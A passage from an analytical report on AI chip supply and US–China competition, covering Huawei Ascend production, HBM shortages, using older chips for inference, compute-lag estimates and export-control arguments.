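H100e overstates the Huawei site's training capacity because it counts the 910C's 8-bit integer speed, and the chip can't train in FP8. In FP16, Horinger's peak is about 8×10^19 FLOP/s. If the whole campus worked as one cluster, it could do the reference run in about 180 days at 40% utilization or 240 days at 30%. Colossus 2, at its August size, would need about 13 days in FP16.

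Epoch AI expects Huawei's Horinger campus to grow to 141,000 H100e in early 2028, and Xataka reports that the target for a sister campus at Wuhu is about 151,000 by the end of 2027. Epoch AI expects two American sites, QTS Cedar Rapids and Meta Hyperion, to pass 3 million by the start of 2028. The largest Chinese site in Epoch AI's site-by-site data, Alibaba's at Zhangbei, has about 130,000 H100e.

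### Huawei's output and the HBM limit

A Chinese developer can expand a fleet of weaker chips only as fast as Huawei and its rivals can make them. Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 Nvidia H100s. That is under 4% of Nvidia's output, and no more than 6% at the upper end of the uncertainty range.

| Huawei's estimated 2026 production | Chips | Memory |
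|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Cheaper memory, not HBM |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled HBM, and HBM smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese-made HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

The reference run needs about 145,000 Ascend 950s in FP8 or 192,000 910Cs in FP16, so on paper the year's production could support nine or ten such runs at once, at 40% utilization. But every other use of AI in China competes for the same chips, and Huawei's executives have said the company keeps very little for itself.

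The supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits how many chips Huawei can make. Chinese companies bought more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM before US controls took effect in December 2024, enough for 1 to 2 million Ascend chips, and Epoch AI expects that stock to run out this year. After that, Huawei will depend on smuggling and on two domestic suppliers, CXMT and the smaller XMC. With only domestic HBM, Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. If Huawei also got ten times as much HBM through smuggling, worth over $40 billion, its output would still reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

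Epoch AI splits the gap into the amount of usable HBM each company gets and the amount of arithmetic each pairs with a gigabyte of it:

| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei, using Chinese HBM only | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Computing per GB of memory | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total computing | nearly 200 times | about 100 times |

More Chinese memory closes the gap less than one might expect, because each Huawei chip will be further behind by the time the memory arrives. In an optimistic case for 2030, with eighteen times as many wafers going to HBM as at the end of 2026, Epoch AI estimates output of 12 to 18 million H100 equivalents a year, only 12 to 18% of what it expects from Nvidia in 2028.

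The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that even if Huawei increased its output a hundredfold by 2027, it would not reach half of Nvidia's. That roughly fits the 200-fold gap for chips with Chinese HBM, but not Huawei's actual 2026 output of 880,000 H100 equivalents, because a hundred times that would be nearly four times Nvidia's output.

### Giving old chips the other work

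A developer can benefit from its old chips without training on them. It can move other work onto them, such as answering users' requests, running experiments or generating text for reinforcement learning, and train on the new chips that this frees.

Older chips often compare better with new ones at bandwidth-limited generation than at pretraining, because they lag less in memory bandwidth than in computing speed. The table compares two ways to complete the reference run in FP8. The weaker chips can either train the model themselves or take over bandwidth-limited generation from 32,000 B200s, which then do the run.

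| Chip | Number needed to train directly | Number needed to free 32,000 B200s |
|---|---|---|
| A100 (80 GB) | 464,000 | 128,000 |
| H20 | 489,000 | 64,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 192,000 | 80,000 |
| H100 | 73,000 | 76,000 |
| Ascend 950PR | 145,000 | 160,000 |

The indirect route takes fewer than a third as many A100s as the direct one, and about an eighth as many H20s. It also puts the old chips on work that tolerates failures better than training does. It saves no H100s or 950PRs, because they trail the B200 by about as much in bandwidth as in arithmetic speed.

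Nvidia's claim that its Blackwell racks generate text 30 times as fast per chip as the H200 is a best case. The Institute for Progress attributes a factor of 2 to running Blackwell in FP4, 3.5 to linking 72 chips where the H200 has only eight, and 2.5 to ignoring that H200s are cheaper. Without these three factors, Blackwell is only 1.7 times as good per dollar. However, industry experts told the Institute that a large mixture-of-experts model answering at normal commercial speed would cost 2.5 to 5 times as much per unit of work on H200s in ordinary eight-chip servers. Old chips therefore suit dense or small models, overnight jobs and synthetic data better than a fast chat service built on a huge model.

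Frontier developers have a lot of this other work. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025. The reference run in FP8 would take about 4% of that fleet for 100 days. Roughly half of OpenAI's computing in 2025 went to serving users. Epoch AI had found that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs, and that other labs show the same pattern. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that American labs now spend more than half of their computing on reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024, and much of that is text generation too.

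Moving serving onto older chips frees new chips for training only if the developer has new chips. OpenAI can move serving work that takes hundreds of thousands of H100e onto Hoppers, but a Chinese laboratory with 20,000 smuggled Blackwells can free at most 20,000 chips. Chinese companies use this approach as far as they can, and Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reported in late 2025 that Chinese chips had begun to serve popular models.

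### Racing a rival with newer chips

Each step up in capability takes several times more computing than the last, so halving a developer's computing cuts its capability by less than half. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues from this that American labs could give up a large share of their computing and lose less ground than people expect. The same reasoning applies to developers limited to older chips.

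The Institute for Progress has an estimate of the size of the effect. According to Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, it calculated that a 16-fold American advantage in training compute would produce a lead of about 13 months if Chinese developers could not learn from American models' outputs. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling is worth a little over three months:

**lag in months ≈ 3.25 × log₂(compute ratio)**

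A developer with as many H100s as its rival has B200s would trail by about four months. With the same number of A100s, it would trail by about nine months if the rival trains in FP16 and just over twelve if the rival trains in FP8. These handicaps are much smaller than they sound when stated as "7 times as many chips".

The delays stay small only if both developers keep adding chips at the same rate. The largest training runs grow about fivefold a year, which is 2.3 doublings, so a developer whose fleet stops growing falls another seven and a half months behind every year. A stock of old chips can therefore keep a developer near the frontier only for a short time.

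Measured gaps between American and Chinese models are shorter than 13 months. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the gap at six and a half months across dozens of tests. In May, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, a US government agency placed DeepSeek-V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models, and near the level of GPT-5. The agency found that the gap was widening, while an independent index showed it holding steady. The Institute attributes the shorter measured gaps to distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a better one. It estimates that distillation makes up roughly half of the 13 months.

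None of this is a clean test of weak chips, because Chinese models depend heavily on American chips. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) reports the Institute's estimate that Chinese developers have access to 4.6 million H100e, including about 1 million that they rent abroad. The Institute expects this to grow to 8.8 million in 2027, with about 65% of it in US-designed chips. The 16-fold ratio must refer to the computing available for training, which is much harder to measure. Some accounts imply that it covers all installed chips, but sixteen times 4.6 million is 74 million H100e, more than the world has. Pilz and colleagues, counting known AI supercomputers in early 2025, found a ratio of only five to one.

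A better test may be under way. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Zhipu delayed its releases after the US tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies. The article cites an estimate that the gap between Chinese and American models could grow to nine months, but that would reflect American labs' new defenses against distillation as well as the loss of chips.

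### Reaching a level that others have already reached

A developer who only wants to match last year's best model is much better off. Algorithms improve, so the same capability takes less computing every year, and someone with a penalty can wait until the improvement has cancelled it:

**wait = doubling time of algorithmic efficiency × log₂(penalty)**

If efficiency doubles every 8.4 months, offsetting a tenfold penalty takes 3.3 doublings, or about 28 months. The penalty is measured against the chips the leader trained on, so newer chips released in the meantime don't lengthen the wait.

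The calculation depends heavily on the doubling time for algorithms, which the Institute's 13-month estimate can roughly check. If a 16-fold gap closes in 13 months, computing and algorithms together improve about 13-fold a year. Computing grows fivefold a year, which leaves 2.6-fold for algorithms, or a doubling every 8.8 months. ChinaTalk puts the lag without copying at 13 to 14 months, and a 14-month lag gives a doubling time of 10.8 months. With a 13-month lag and computing growing only fourfold a year, the doubling time would be about seven months. The older figure of 8.4 months therefore still looks reasonable, though this check depends on the accuracy of the 16-fold ratio.

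| Penalty in cost | Example | Wait at 8.4 months per doubling | Wait at 10.8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | H200 against B300, in FP8 | 5 months | 6 months |
| 3.0 | A100 against B300, both in FP16 | 13 months | 17 months |
| 6.1 | A100 in FP16 against B300 in FP8 | 22 months | 28 months |
| 10 | 2020 chips in 2027, as CNAS projected | 28 months | 36 months |

A developer with a tenfold penalty doesn't have to wait the full 28 months if it is willing to spend more. If the productivity of each operation doubles every 8.4 months, the developer could match the model after about 20 months for twice the leader's original cost. After 28 months, however, the leaders' largest runs would use about 42 times as much computing as at the start, and each operation would be ten times as productive.

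The wait also depends on the follower learning the better algorithms. It might read about them in papers, hire people who know them or copy models. If it had to discover them itself, it would need computing for experiments, which old chips would also slow. Distillation, which trains one model on the output of another, can make the wait much shorter. Hindustan Times describes a small DeepSeek model whose score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after training on 800,000 examples written by DeepSeek's strongest model.

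### If nobody could buy new chips

A war over Taiwan or an international agreement could cut off everyone's supply of new chips. No newly made chips would then be available to replace old ones, but the present stock is so new that Hoppers and A100s would add little to it. Together they provide nearly 5 million H100e, compared with about 24 million in Blackwells and Rubins by the end of 2026. Adding them would increase the stock by about as much as two and a half months of its recent growth.

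Training runs could keep growing for some time after a halt. Running at 40% of its FP16 peak, Colossus 2 at its latest reported size could do about 5×10^27 FLOP in 100 days, five times as much as GPT-6 Astra took. That is enough for one more year of growth at the rate of fivefold a year. A second year of growth would take about 7 million H100e spread over many sites, roughly a quarter of all the Nvidia chips in the world. Runs could also last longer than 100 days.

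After that, progress would depend on algorithms alone, and the lag between developers would grow. With algorithmic efficiency doubling every 8.4 months, a developer with one-sixteenth of the computing power would be almost three years behind instead of 13 months, even though the difference in what the models can do would be the same. Developers who held Blackwells on the day of the halt would keep their lead, and everyone else could no longer catch up by buying new chips.

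Algorithmic progress might slow too, since most research computing goes to experiments. Epoch AI ignores chip retirements because new sales far exceed them, but during a long halt in sales, retirements would shrink the installed stock every year. How quickly large fleets fail after year five is still mostly unknown.

### The policy positions

Supporters of export controls argue that weaker chips put developers at a prohibitive disadvantage. CNAS projected that a developer limited to 2020 chips would face a cost penalty of about tenfold by 2027, and Epoch AI finds that Huawei can't make enough chips to compensate for their lower speed. The supply argument is strong, since Huawei remains far behind even under generous assumptions about smuggled memory. The best reply is that Chinese developers rent, smuggle and stockpile chips newer than 2020, and their models are only six to nine months behind.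 Supporters can answer that the short lag depends on access to American chips and models, which Washington and the labs are now restricting. The first reports from Zhipu are consistent with that, but they cover only a few weeks.

The Institute for Progress makes a different argument for export controls, that recent older chips are too good to sell to China. It estimated that without exports or smuggling, the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much of the AI computing power produced in 2026 as China. Unlimited H200 sales would cut that to 1.2 to 6.7 times. The Council on Foreign Relations estimated that 3 million H200s would give China more computing power than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029. The Institute is right that an H200 is nearly a frontier chip for training in FP8, where its cost penalty is 50%. But the penalty grows to about five times if rivals train fully in FP4,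 and Nvidia has already trained a 550-billion-parameter model mostly in FP4. Even in FP8, Rubin is almost nine times as fast as an H200. The Institute's argument was strongest in late 2025 and weakens with each new chip generation. Beijing has also kept most legal H200s out of China.

Commentators at Brookings and Chatham House have argued that efficiency gains outpace hardware limits, so export controls mainly lead Chinese developers to use computing more efficiently. Kyle Chan, in written testimony to a US House committee in April 2026, also links China's focus on efficient models partly to its shortage of computing and capital. DeepSeek-V3 is an example. The delay calculation supports the argument when the goal is to match an earlier model, because a 50% penalty disappears in about five months.

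Efficiency gains do much less to make up for weaker chips in a race, because the leaders use the same gains and have more chips to apply them to. Epoch AI makes this point about software that needs less memory bandwidth, which would ease both Huawei's shortage and Nvidia's. Some of the apparent efficiency also comes from using the outputs of leading models. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic found five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months, and that Anthropic claims new defenses have since cut such collection by 90 to 99%. If those defenses hold, Chinese releases in 2027 will be a much better measure of how far efficiency alone can go on weaker chips.
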